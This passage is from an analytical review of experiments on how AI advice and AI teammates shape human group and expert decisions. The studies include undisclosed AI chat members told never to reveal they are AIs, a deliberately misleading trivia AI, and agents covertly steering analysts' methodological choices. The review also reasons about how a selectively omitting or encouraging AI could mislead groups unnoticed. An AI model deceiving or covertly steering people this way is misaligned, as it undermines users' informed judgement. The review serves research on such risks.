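Having people vote before they hear from the AI is better in all three cases. The group still isn't safe from a hostile AI, because the AI's vote counts for more than any one person's. But the AI can't also change other people's votes, as an adviser does.

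### Fast and slow AI cues

A drone observer may have no time to record a first answer. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) used the same task to compare an AI that gave its opinion immediately with one that took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds. The fast AI was right 78% of the time and the slow one 90%. All the objects appeared in dim light, and a computer again assembled the teams afterwards.

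| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual, AI right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Average individual, AI wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Team of eight, AI wrong | 74.2% | 100.0% |
| Team of eight with brain signals added, fast AI wrong | 81.8% | – |

These team votes gave more weight to people who responded faster. The researchers conclude that an instant cue produces "blind compliance", while a delayed one gives people time to form their own view, which creates a conflict when the AI disagrees. With the slow AI, adding brain signals mainly helped smaller teams. When the AI was wrong, it raised accuracy for teams of four from 85.9% to 92.8%.

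The individual results fit this explanation. Under the copying model, people followed the fast AI about 37% of the time and the slow one about 29%. But the two AIs differed in accuracy as well as speed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. One might expect people to follow a more accurate AI more often, so accuracy is less likely to explain the result. A simpler possibility is that some participants pressed the button before the slow AI's cue appeared, so it could not have influenced them.

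The perfect score for teams of eight is hard to interpret. If all votes counted equally, every possible team of eight could be right only if no more than three of the 17 participants were wrong about any object. The average individual would have to be right at least 82% of the time, but the actual figure was 61.1%. The extra weight for fast responses must have made a large difference, or the researchers may have counted people who ran out of time as wrong individually but left them out of the team vote. The score is also based on only about 15 objects for which the AI gave misleading advice, because the AI was 90% accurate.

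The 2025 and 2026 papers describe their participants in the same words, as 17 people, ten of them women, with an average age of 24.2. If they are the same people, the second experiment is not an independent replication of the first. Parts of the 2026 paper's methods section still refer to alternating blocks of high and low workload, although the lighting supposedly never changed.

### Whether simulated teams can stand in for real ones

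Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using simulated teams is the main limitation of both studies, but argue that it suits remote operations, where people often contribute to a joint result without meeting. This defence is fair when observers work separately and software combines their button presses, because a simulated team then closely resembles a real one. Even so, people who know that others are also voting might concentrate less or rely more on the AI.

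The number of simulated decisions makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Both papers cite more than 11.7 million decision points as a reason for confidence. But 17 people can form at most two eight-person teams with no members in common, and any two of the 24,310 simulated teams share nearly four members on average. The 2025 paper reports a test statistic of t = 244.70 for its comparison of brain-signal weighting with majority voting. That value is so large mostly because a computer can combine the same 17 people in many ways, and the resulting teams are not independent observations. Any evidence that the results would hold for other people and objects comes from those 17 participants and the few dozen misleading objects they saw.

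He and colleagues also used simulated committees, but their results depend much less on a few unusual people because each condition had 84 trainees. They compared the conditions with statistical tests on both individual trainees and committees. Their 30 scans are still a small sample of the cases a hospital would see.

Neither set of simulations can predict what happens when members talk before deciding. Discussion could spread the AI's error if confident followers persuade members who had doubts, or correct it if someone explains what they saw. In the 2025 drone study, the average eight-person team had three or four members who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but they had no chance to tell the others.

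## Whether group discussion corrects wrong AI advice

Whether discussion corrects an AI's error or spreads it depends partly on how the group settles disagreements.

Suppose an AI gives a group the wrong answer to a question with two options. Each member first decides alone and has the same independent chance of accepting the AI's answer. The table shows how often the group ends up wrong.

| Chance that each member accepts the wrong answer | Three people follow the majority | Three people follow anyone who has the right answer | Two people let the AI settle disagreements |
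|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 6% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 34% | 91% |

Discussion is an effective check on the AI if one member who is right can convince the others. This is plausible for a logic puzzle, where that member can show why the AI's answer fails. If the group follows its majority, discussion removes mistakes that few members believe but entrenches those that most believe. A pair that lets the AI settle disagreements does worse than either person would alone.

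### Teams that divide the facts among their members

Discussion should be most useful when each person knows something the others don't. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues tested this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (2025) with a hidden-profile task, a standard exercise in which the best choice becomes clear only when people pool their information. Students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job.

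There were ten favourable and unfavourable facts about each candidate. Each student memorised one of three sheets, which listed six facts per candidate. Four of the six were on every sheet, and the other two were on no other sheet. Gamma was the best candidate, but every sheet made Gamma look the worst.

| | Gamma | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| One sheet | 3 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |
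| Two sheets combined | 5 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 4 bad |
| All three sheets | 7 good, 3 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |

The students named their preferred candidate and then talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Some teams could also question "Alex", a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The researchers introduced Alex as part of the team but didn't tell the students how much information it had. In one condition, it had all the facts and recommended Gamma. In another, it replaced the third person, had only a single sheet and recommended one of the weaker candidates. The final sample was 215 students in 81 teams.

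| Team | Number of teams | Chose Gamma | Facts from only one sheet that the team mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 25 | 28.0% | 39% |
| Three people, fully informed AI | 28 | 67.9% | 79% |
| Two people, partly informed AI | 28 | 28.6% | 58% |

The human teams chose correctly barely more often than the 25% expected from choosing at random. The fully informed AI more than doubled the success rate. Teams with the partly informed AI shared more facts than human teams did but didn't choose better.

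People's beliefs before the discussion mattered a great deal, except in teams with the fully informed AI. Zercher and colleagues report how many successful teams included someone who preferred Gamma from the start, and the other counts follow from their test statistics.

| Teams that chose Gamma | Someone preferred Gamma beforehand | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 6 of 11 | 1 of 14 |
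| Two people, partly informed AI | 8 of 11 | 0 of 17 |

The left-hand column is good evidence that discussion can correct an AI. When at least one student already had the right answer, most teams chose it, even though Alex recommended somebody else. When nobody started with the right answer (right-hand column), teams almost never reached it through discussion, although even the two-person teams had enough facts between them to identify Gamma without Alex's help.

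Teams also rejected bad advice more often than they chose a better candidate. Of the 22 teams advised by the partly informed AI, 9 chose the candidate it recommended and 13 rejected its advice. Only 8 teams chose Gamma, so at least 5 of the 13 rejected one weak candidate and picked another.

Zercher and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to mistrust. Students gave the partly informed AI an average trust score of 3.21 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for the fully informed one. They expressed doubts about the partly informed AI's answers more than twice as often, and it had to repeat its information more often. The researchers explain this by social validation, the tendency to believe information that somebody else can confirm. Nobody could confirm the facts that only Alex had, but when Alex had all three sheets, every fact it listed was also on some student's sheet.

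The students were right to doubt the partly informed AI's recommendation, but they undervalued its facts, which were true and supported Gamma. The researchers measured trust only after the discussion, so mistrust may have resulted from the disagreement rather than caused it.

Listing facts seems to have mattered more than recommending a candidate. Of the 22 teams that got the full list from the fully informed AI, 18 chose Gamma. Of the six that didn't get the list, only one chose Gamma, a figure calculated from the paper's totals. These numbers are small, and because teams decided what to ask, those that requested the list may simply have been more thorough.

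The experiment can't show that discussion protects teams from bad advice. Human teams already performed close to chance, so a misleading AI had little room to lower their performance. The human teams also had the same three sheets as the teams with the partly informed AI, so that AI did about as well as the person it replaced. Nobody made the choice alone with the AI's help, so there is no measure of what discussion added.

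Alex was honest in both conditions, since it recommended the candidate its facts supported. But an AI that knew everything and wanted Alpha to get the job could show the team only one sheet. The students would see true facts and a sensible-looking recommendation, just as the teams with the partly informed AI did. This omission would appear to lower the success rate by 39 percentage points compared with the fully informed AI, but it would appear harmless compared with having no AI.

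### Groups and individuals with the same AI

To find out what discussion adds, researchers need to give the same advice to groups and individuals. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, did this with 93 individuals and 92 groups recruited online. Participants judged whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several US states have used. The researchers aimed for groups of three, but some were smaller, since the 92 groups had only 233 people in total. Each group discussed the case in a text chat until everyone agreed.

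Participants practised with feedback and then judged six cases without it. Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall.

Groups can agree with COMPAS more often than individuals do without being more influenced by it. If each person agrees with it 70% of the time, a majority of three will do so 78% of the time, even if discussion doesn't make its prediction more persuasive. COMPAS also appears to have influenced the discussions. In the chat logs, some people used its prediction as the starting point for their own, and some groups used it to settle disagreements.

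The lack of any difference in accuracy is unsurprising. COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases the researchers drew from, so groups that followed it more often would gain only slightly more right answers than they lost. Eight extra percentage points of agreement would raise accuracy by about one point. If the AI had been more accurate, the groups' deference could have looked like good judgement.

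Chiang and colleagues also found that groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS. This suggests that discussion can strengthen justified doubt as well as mistaken belief. In an exploratory analysis, groups whose members had judged earlier cases differently relied on COMPAS less but weren't more accurate.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups were harder to mislead than individuals. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with four possible answers each. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest worked in groups of four. For each puzzle, a simulated chatbot gave a scripted answer and a reason for it. Thirteen of its answers were right and six were wrong. The researchers made the first nine right to build trust.

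Participants first answered alone. Some groups then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. Other groups talked for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's and had another minute to reconsider.

| | First answers | After talking, before the AI | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first | 57.9% | – | 78.9% |
| Groups that talked first | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |
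| Individuals with the AI | – | – | 69.1% |
| The AI alone | – | – | 68.4% |

For groups, the first answers are an average of the members' own answers, weighted by confidence.

Groups switched from a correct first answer to a wrong final one after wrong AI advice significantly less often than individuals did. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. So the groups don't seem to have resisted bad advice by ignoring the AI altogether.

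Natali and colleagues plot how often individuals and groups caught the AI's errors but don't state the rates. Their accuracy figures do set a lower limit for each. Individuals were right in 289 of 418 cases and the AI's advice was right in 286, so individuals must have been right in at least three of the 132 cases where the AI was wrong, or 2%. The same calculation for groups gives at least 11 of 42, or 26%. The true rates are probably higher for both, because neither is likely to have got every puzzle right when the AI did.

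These figures come from very few groups. The paper mentions six, but its statistics and its average numbers of men and women per group fit seven. Its tests also seem to count each puzzle as a separate observation, although the same four people in each group answered all 19. Neither type of group was significantly more accurate than the AI.

Natali and colleagues describe discussion with peers as the most powerful way to improve performance, but their numbers don't support this very well. In the groups that talked first, the discussion before the AI's advice cut the number of errors from 38 to 32. Seeing the advice and talking again then cut it to 19. Some of that larger improvement may have come from the extra minute of discussion, but much of it probably came from the AI.

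The groups that talked first were less easily misled than those that saw the AI's answer first, but they rejected good advice more often. The researchers suspect groupthink, in which members suppress doubts once a shared view has formed. That would fit the idea that discussion acts as an amplifier, since a group that has already agreed on an answer will defend it whether right or wrong. But these groups had only half as long to consider the AI's advice, which could explain the same results.

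Students who discussed the puzzles in groups reported significantly more trust in AI after the experiment than before it, even though the chatbot had been wrong on six of the last ten puzzles.

The type of question could explain why groups resisted wrong advice in the logic puzzle experiment and followed it more often in the one on reoffending. A student who has solved a puzzle can demonstrate the solution, and the others can check each step. Nobody can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend, so a group can consider little except how many people hold each view and what COMPAS predicts. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The students answered in groups of four and heard the AI's reasons, while the online groups were smaller and saw only a prediction.

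### When people can check the answer

Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024), in *When in Doubt!*, varied how much people could work out for themselves. They asked 256 people, working in pairs, to choose the best of ten travel routes. Each pair did three tasks, with either four or eight factors to consider, such as fares and travel times. Some pairs had exact values, while others had only ranges or probabilities for conditions such as traffic and weather. The partners chose separately, discussed their choices in a chat, received the AI's recommendation and then agreed on a final answer. The AI was right on two of the three tasks.

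More complicated tasks lowered the pairs' final accuracy from 79% to 62%, and uncertain information lowered it from 91% to 51%. The researchers don't report separately how pairs responded to right and wrong advice. However, if agreement with the AI refers to the pairs' final answers, the overall figures limit how pairs could have responded to each.

| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
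|---|---|---|
| Individuals' first answers right | 87% | 45% |
| Pairs' final answers right | 91% | 51% |
| Pairs agreed with the AI | 65% | 43% |
| Wrong advice that pairs followed | at most 11% | at most 38% |
| Right advice that pairs rejected | 3–8% | 36–55% |

When pairs had exact information, they were excellent at telling good advice from bad. But most people had already found the right route before they talked or saw the AI's recommendation, so discussion can't explain much of this success. It may mainly have helped people who already had the right answer to keep it.

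When the information was uncertain, the pairs would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 67% of the time. They rejected at least a third of its correct recommendations. They spent longer talking after they saw its advice, an average of 108 seconds compared with 91, but this didn't make them good at recognising when the AI was right.

These results suggest that groups don't always defer to an AI when they can't check its answer. The groups judging defendants followed COMPAS more than individuals did, but the pairs planning uncertain journeys often ignored an AI that performed better than they did. Salimzadeh and Gadiraju did not test individuals using the AI, so the pairs may still have followed it more than people working alone would have. The pairs' improvement over their first answers is also hard to interpret, because they had talked to each other and seen the AI's recommendation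 before giving their final answers.

The experiments best support the error-check account when someone has the right answer and can defend it, as in the logic puzzles and the hiring teams with a member who already preferred Gamma. The amplifier account fits the hiring teams in which no member did, and the groups that agreed with COMPAS more often whether or not it was right. Both accounts could describe the same group on different questions. For teams, AI advice is therefore most worrying on questions that no member could answer alone, because discussion is least likely to correct it there.

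None of these four experiments used an AI that was trying to mislead people. COMPAS and the route planner were fallible, and Alex lacked information. The scripted chatbot came closest, because it gave a run of right answers first and then wrong answers with reasons to support them. But its script was fixed in advance, so it couldn't save its wrong answers for puzzles the group found hard or side with a member who was already wrong.

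Every team in Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game, which included a hostile AI, could chat, so the game can't show whether talking made the players easier or harder to mislead. In a group of three that follows its majority, an AI that backs one mistaken player only has to persuade one of the other two for the discussion to reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

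## How an AI participant changes the attention people give each other

Discussion can correct an AI's mistake only if group members listen to each other. An AI that joins the conversation might change how much they listen, even if few of them rely on its answers. Points and counts of switched answers don't measure this, so researchers study the text of the conversation and ask members afterwards how the team felt.

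### A talkative teammate in a rescue dilemma

In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked small groups of undergraduates whether to send rescuers up a mountain to save a stranded climber as a storm approached. The groups had about 18 minutes to discuss this by text chat and had to justify their decision to the authority that would approve it. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and had not registered a route.

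According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 17 groups had three students each, and the other 16 had two students and an AI. The AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model now several releases old. The researchers called it "Clever Lamarr" and told it to talk like a fellow student instead of an assistant. Graffius's *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (2026) adds that they limited its messages to 50 tokens each, or roughly 40 words.

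The researchers measured the conversations with Group Communication Analysis, which calculates how each message relates to earlier ones. The standard version represents each message as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its subject matter. The similarity of two messages is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 if the messages cover the same subjects in the same proportions and about 0 if they have nothing in common.

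| Measure | Standard calculation |
|---|---|
| Participation | the member's share of all messages, compared with an equal share |
| Responsivity | average similarity of the member's messages to other members' recent ones |
| Social impact | average similarity of other members' messages to the member's recent ones |
| Internal cohesion | average similarity of the member's messages to their own recent ones |
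| Newness | the part of a message that earlier messages don't already cover |
| Communication density | the length of the message's vector relative to its number of words |

Suppose messages can cover only two subjects, the storm and the climber's recklessness. Ana writes only about the storm, so her vector is (1, 0). Ben replies mostly about the climber but also mentions the storm, so his is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.6, which makes Ben fairly responsive to Ana. To calculate newness, the method splits Ben's vector into the part that Ana has already covered, with a length of 0.6, and the remainder, with a length of 0.8:

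newness = 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.57.

If the AI then writes about the storm again, its message has a newness of 0 but a similarity of 1 to Ana's. A member who repeats others' messages will therefore look very responsive. Typical scores are much lower than in this example because real conversations cover many more subjects and the method averages over many pairs of messages with little in common.

### Less response between the students

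The AI wrote more than either student in all 16 groups. It ranked first or joint first for internal cohesion in 14 groups, not in all 16 as stated in the paper's abstract. Its messages contained significantly less new information than the students' and had a lower density. Its responsivity and social impact did not differ significantly from theirs, so the students weren't just ignoring it.

SmarterArticles reports these averages for the students:

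| | Students with an AI | Students in all-human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Responsivity | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| Social impact | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Belonging (survey) | 4.58 | 5.27 |

Responsivity and social impact were both about a third lower in the groups with an AI. These are one finding, because whenever Ben picks up something Ana wrote, his responsivity and her social impact rise together. Under the standard formula, the two measures have the same group average, and the scores in the table are almost identical.

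The students in AI groups also participated less. SmarterArticles presents this as important because each of them had one fewer student to share the conversation with. But if the researchers used the standard measure, each member's share of the group's messages, the result follows automatically. If the AI writes the most in a group of three, it writes more than a third of the messages, so the two students average less than a third each. In an all-human group, the average is exactly a third.

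The drop in responsivity is more informative, but it has two possible explanations besides the AI. Students in the all-human groups had two human partners instead of one, and the researchers acknowledge that group size could account for some of the difference. The standard formula also averages a student's responsivity over every other member, including the AI, so a lower score could mean that students responded less to each other, less to the AI than they would have to a third student, or both. Comparing these groups with pairs of students working without an AI would help, as would separate scores for each pair of members.

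In the survey, students with an AI teammate reported a weaker sense of belonging and felt less strongly that everyone had an equal voice. The difference in belonging was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Within the AI groups, students felt less valued when the AI took up more of the conversation (r = −0.52). With 16 groups, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.81 to −0.03, so the relationship could be very strong or almost nonexistent. The AI may have made students feel unimportant by talking too much, or students who already felt unimportant may have written less, which would have increased the AI's share.

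Graffius points out that the researchers never varied how much the AI talked. An experiment that randomly assigned groups to a talkative or a quiet version of the same AI could test whether its dominance caused the loss of attention. He also notes that the groups with an AI included only three men, so it is hard to know whether the results apply equally to men.

Nixon and colleagues conclude that the gap between AI groups and all-human groups was "immediate rather than emergent". They ran four tests for changes around the moment when the groups learned about the climber's recklessness, and found no difference in how the two kinds of group changed. This suggests that the gap already existed in the first half of the conversation. The result is weaker evidence that the gap existed from the first few messages, since a gap that built up over five minutes would also have been present by the midpoint.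 With only 33 groups, the tests could also easily have missed a moderate change later on.

A short chat also can't show whether people adapt. *Out of sync* (2026), a five-week study of an AI teammate, found that people's views of their team's collaboration could improve while their ratings of the AI's helpfulness stayed low. The AI's tendency to dominate appears to be more general. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Irvine study, describes a GPT-4 teammate that also took a leading role and was wordy, repetitive and socially detached.

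### Why speaking often is not being believed

Similarity scores like these describe what a member writes about, not how much of their judgement comes from each of the others. Converting the scores to percentages can make them look like influence weights. If Ana's messages have an average similarity of 0.06 to Ben's and 0.09 to the AI's, dividing each score by the total gives Ben 40% and the AI 60%.

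Similarity can't reliably distinguish agreement from disagreement. The standard method gives "The storm is too dangerous" and "The storm isn't too dangerous" almost the same vector, because "not" carries little information about the subject and the method ignores word order. If Ana spends ten minutes arguing against everything the AI suggests, she will look highly responsive to it. Two people can also write similar messages without influencing each other, because the task gives everyone the same storm and climber to discuss.

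*Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* reports an experiment in which 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle with a voice assistant. The assistant gave either helpful or misleading information, in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice. The researchers examined how each of its remarks changed the conversation. Teams adopted the assistant's words, including words only loosely related to the puzzle, even when they recognised that the assistant was unhelpful and didn't trust it.

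The AI in that experiment could therefore steer the conversation without convincing anyone. Such steering could harm a decision if a team spent its limited time discussing a useless idea and never reached a better one. An influence matrix would probably not show this effect, because members who distrusted the AI would give it few points.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), which seems to report the same experiment, also found that teams with an unhelpful, robotic-sounding AI adopted the least of its language but were the most cohesive, judging by their use of words such as "we" and "they". The researchers suggest that the robotic voice made it easier to treat the AI as an outsider. If the 20 teams were divided evenly, each condition had only five, so this result needs replication. It does suggest that the loss of attention in the Irvine groups is not inevitable, and that an AI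 that passes for a member of the group may do more social damage than one that is obviously an outsider.

An AI can also have a lot of influence without saying anything. The AI in Musaffar and colleagues' trivia game never wrote in the chat, so comparing members' messages would not have revealed its effect on the players.

Text measures have two advantages over points. They track a conversation minute by minute without asking people what influenced them, and they have no fixed total, so they can show Ana becoming less responsive to Ben without becoming more responsive to anyone else. Researchers could combine the strengths of both by asking members for private answers at several moments during the chat, and test whether the members whose words others reuse are also the ones who change people's minds.

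### AI teammates that nobody announced

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put AIs into group chats without telling the participants. They analysed data from 905 of the 1,047 people who entered the study online. These people were in 572 groups of three, each with zero, one or two AI members. Every member, human or AI, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

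Each group did one of three tasks. In the first, members imagined that they had crash-landed in extreme cold and ranked salvaged items by importance for survival, and the researchers compared these rankings with an expert ranking. In the second, they decided how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and several pedestrians. In the third, they invented a film plot. Participants did the task alone, discussed it for ten minutes and then did it alone again.

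The researchers gave each AI one of two personas. A supportive AI encouraged the others, affirmed their ideas and looked for agreement. A contrarian AI questioned assumptions and argued against whatever consensus was forming. The researchers instructed both to be constructive, to make occasional small errors to seem human, and never to reveal that they were AIs.

These AIs had less opportunity to dominate than the one in the Irvine study. Each checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, or roughly 12 messages in ten minutes. None could post more than three times in a row.

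After the discussion, participants labelled each teammate as a human, an AI or "not sure". They correctly identified 30.8% of the AIs but also labelled 27.6% of the humans as AIs, so they were barely more likely to suspect an AI than a person.

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, analysed 1,572 such judgements from 786 people. They found a d′, a measure of how well people distinguish two categories, of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257), where 0 is no better than chance. The paper uses the same tasks and personas as the first one, and its rates of right and wrong judgements about humans match the earlier figures exactly, so it is probably a second analysis of many of the same people rather than an independent replication.

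The conversations contained enough clues for a computer classifier to separate the AIs from the humans very accurately. People relied instead on impressions, such as how quickly or smoothly somebody wrote, that were only weakly related to who was an AI.

### How the personas affected the groups

Yan, Han and colleagues surveyed participants on psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up, make mistakes and ask for help without anyone holding it against them. Two researchers, who didn't know which groups included AIs, rated the quality of each discussion from its transcript. The table shows how groups with AIs differed from all-human groups, in standard deviations.

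| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two people and a supportive AI | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One person and two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | not significant |

In the film-plot task, the median safety score was about 40 out of 49 with a supportive AI and 35 for two people with a contrarian AI. Satisfaction with the team did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests.

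The numbers in the table may describe only one of the three tasks. The researchers' model lets each persona have a different effect in each task, and under the default settings of the software they used, a persona's main coefficient is its effect in the baseline task. The printed degrees of freedom, 51 to 67, are also about what the groups from a single task would produce. If this reading is right, the claim that the effects hold across all three tasks depends largely on not finding significant differences between tasks, which is much weaker evidence.

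It is also unclear how much the personas changed the way people treated each other. The transcripts included the AIs' own messages, so a supportive AI could raise the discussion score just by writing encouraging messages. Similarly, someone who rates a team as less safe after arguing with a contrarian "Kevin" may be describing only Kevin. Groups with one person and two AIs can't show a change in how people treat each other, because they had no second person. The Irvine study is therefore better evidence about attention between people, despite being much smaller.

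Yan and colleagues tried to explain the effects by counting words in categories such as positive emotion and conflict. Contrarian AIs used less positive language, which partly accounted for the lower discussion quality, but the word categories explained very little of the drop in psychological safety. The researchers suggest that turn-taking or timing might explain the rest. This seems unlikely, because both personas followed the same timing rules and wrote messages of similar length. A simpler explanation is that word counts don't capture what a disagreement is about. "Why would we take the compass?" contains no negative or hostile words but could still discourage the person who suggested taking it.

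### What hiding the AI's identity can separate

People who know that a teammate is an AI react both to what it writes and to the fact that a machine wrote it. If the researchers had disclosed which teammates were AIs, a drop in psychological safety could have come from the contrarian messages, discomfort with AI, or both. Hiding the AI's identity removes most of the reaction to its being a machine, so the difference between the two personas mainly reflects their behaviour.

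To measure the effect of the label, an experiment would need groups who receive the same kinds of message but know that an AI wrote them. Suppose psychological safety averages 5.4 in all-human groups, 4.9 with a hidden contrarian AI and 4.6 with an announced one. The AI's behaviour would account for 0.5 points of the drop and the label for another 0.3. Yan and colleagues had no groups with an announced AI, so their conclusion that disclosure alone is insufficient goes beyond what they tested.

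The study also lacks a comparison with a human who argues as much as the contrarian AI. People might feel just as uncomfortable with that person, in which case the study shows the effect of having a contrarian teammate, whether human or AI.

The researchers call their main finding a "social blindspot", meaning that AIs influence groups whether or not people recognise them. They support this by showing that the effects remained after they controlled for each person's ability to identify AIs. But each person made only two judgements, and people as a whole performed at about chance level. Most of the differences in measured ability were therefore probably luck, and controlling for them would be expected to change very little. The personas' effects on safety and satisfaction also varied with people's detection scores, so awareness may matter.

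### Two kinds of deception

Yan and colleagues deceived participants about who was speaking, but told everybody the truth after the experiment and reported no complaints. Musaffar and colleagues' players knew that their teammate was an AI but didn't know that it was choosing wrong answers on purpose. Labelling every AI would end the first kind of deception but not the second. Checking answers against a reliable source would expose the wrong answers, though it wouldn't reveal who was speaking.

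A hidden AI can mislead a group even if everything it writes about the task is true. If Ana unknowingly chats with two AIs that run on the same model, she may count their agreement as support from two independent people, although both may be repeating the same error. The contrarian AIs were also slightly deceptive because they argued against the group on instruction, not because of the evidence. But they had no particular wrong answer to promote, so the study did not test manipulation towards a bad outcome.

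### Worse relations without worse decisions

Neither study found that an AI made decisions worse. The rescue dilemma has no correct answer, and Graffius notes that the Irvine experiment had no strong measure of decision quality. Students who pay each other less attention might overlook a good argument, but the study can't show whether they did.

Yan, Han and colleagues measured performance by comparing what each person produced alone before and after the discussion. They did not score a joint decision. In the survival task, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people from all-human groups, and people who had worked with two supportive AIs improved by 0.62 more. In the other two tasks, no differences remained significant after correction.

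The survival task is the only one of the three with an expert answer, so it provides the best evidence about accuracy. The researchers attribute the contrarian AI's benefit to dissent, which can make people examine a problem more carefully. The benefit could also have come from the model's training data, which may have included the expert ranking or similar advice because the task is based on an exercise published in 1987. That would explain why two supportive AIs also helped.

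These results make it risky to rely on a group's mood to detect manipulation. The contrarian AI made people feel less safe but may have improved their answers. In the second analysis by Yan and colleagues, participants gave supportive AIs an average trust rating of 5.57 out of 7, compared with 5.47 for human teammates and 4.87 for contrarian AIs. Someone using an AI to get a group to accept a wrong answer would therefore have good reason to make it encouraging, and members might leave feeling that the discussion had gone well.

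## Trials of covert steering on one person at a time

The largest recent trials of covert steering pair each person with one AI. Most of the group experiments involved fewer than a hundred groups, and in several of them the AI gave little more than an answer. In one-on-one trials, researchers can recruit more people, give the AI a hidden aim and let it argue at length, but these trials leave out the ways group members influence each other.

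### A coin flip decides what the agent favours

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. Such an agent gives advice, writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert is supposed to make the important decisions.

The analysts evaluated an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to expand it. To do so, they made four choices about method, each between two defensible options. Turner (2026) gives examples in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could assess the programme's effect on every farm in the cooperative or on a narrower group.

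The researchers secretly picked at random the option each agent would favour. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that they told the agents to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to drop it if the evidence went against it.

Random assignment solves a problem with simple agreement rates, which also count people who already held the AI's view. Suppose 90% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without any advice. Half of the agents favour that measure and half favour the other, so if the agents had no influence, analysts would agree with them in

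0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

of cases. The answer is 50% whatever the analysts prefer, so agreement above 50% is evidence of influence. Nobody needs to know which option is correct, or even whether one is. The trivia game, by contrast, depended on having an answer key.

On average, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. An option's share therefore rose from about 14% when the agent favoured the alternative to 86% when it favoured that option, an effect of 72 percentage points. The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the agreement rate for each choice. The last column below is calculated from those rates, assuming that the draws split evenly.

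| Choice | Analysts who followed the agent | Effect of the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the data | 90% | 80 points |
| How to compare results | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to cover | 81% | 62 points |

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option but only 6% of the time when it agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain very little of the switching.

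Having a view beforehand also seems to have given analysts some protection. If the agent agreed with half of the analysts who had stated a view and disagreed with the other half, about 77% of them ended up with its favoured option (the average of 94% and 60%). The overall figure was 86%, so analysts who hadn't stated a view must then have chosen that option more than 86% of the time. This is only a correlation, and analysts who stated a view early may have been more experienced or more stubborn.

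### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agents also favoured a randomly assigned final recommendation, but this had much less effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. With about 25 analysts in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 18-point difference is roughly −9 to +45 points.

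The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports two tests of the overall recommendation, which also included an option to prolong the programme. The result was significant without adjustments (p = 0.037) but not in the main model, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). Both tests were one-sided, so they could detect an effect only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, making neither result significant.

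The researchers' explanation is that by this stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold of 3–4% for the productivity gain that would justify expansion. This is plausible, but the agent could still have affected the conclusion indirectly, because the numbers depended on the four earlier choices, which it had strongly influenced.

The design probably understates the effect of this indirect route. If the researchers drew each lean separately, some of an agent's preferred methods would often have raised the estimated benefit while others lowered it. An agent steering towards expansion of the programme would favour the option that raised the estimate in every choice. If each choice had one such option, random draws would produce that combination only 1 time in 16. A trial that assigned sets of leans that all favoured the same conclusion would better test how far an agent can steer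 the outcome.

### Honest arguments and unacknowledged influence

The steering was covert because the analysts didn't know that a random draw had set the agent's preferences. But the agent had to argue honestly about the evidence, and both options were reasonable, so an analyst who found its case convincing wasn't making a mistake. TecnoAndroid also notes that people don't give up their intellectual independence just by following a sound argument. The 86% therefore measures influence rather than over-reliance.

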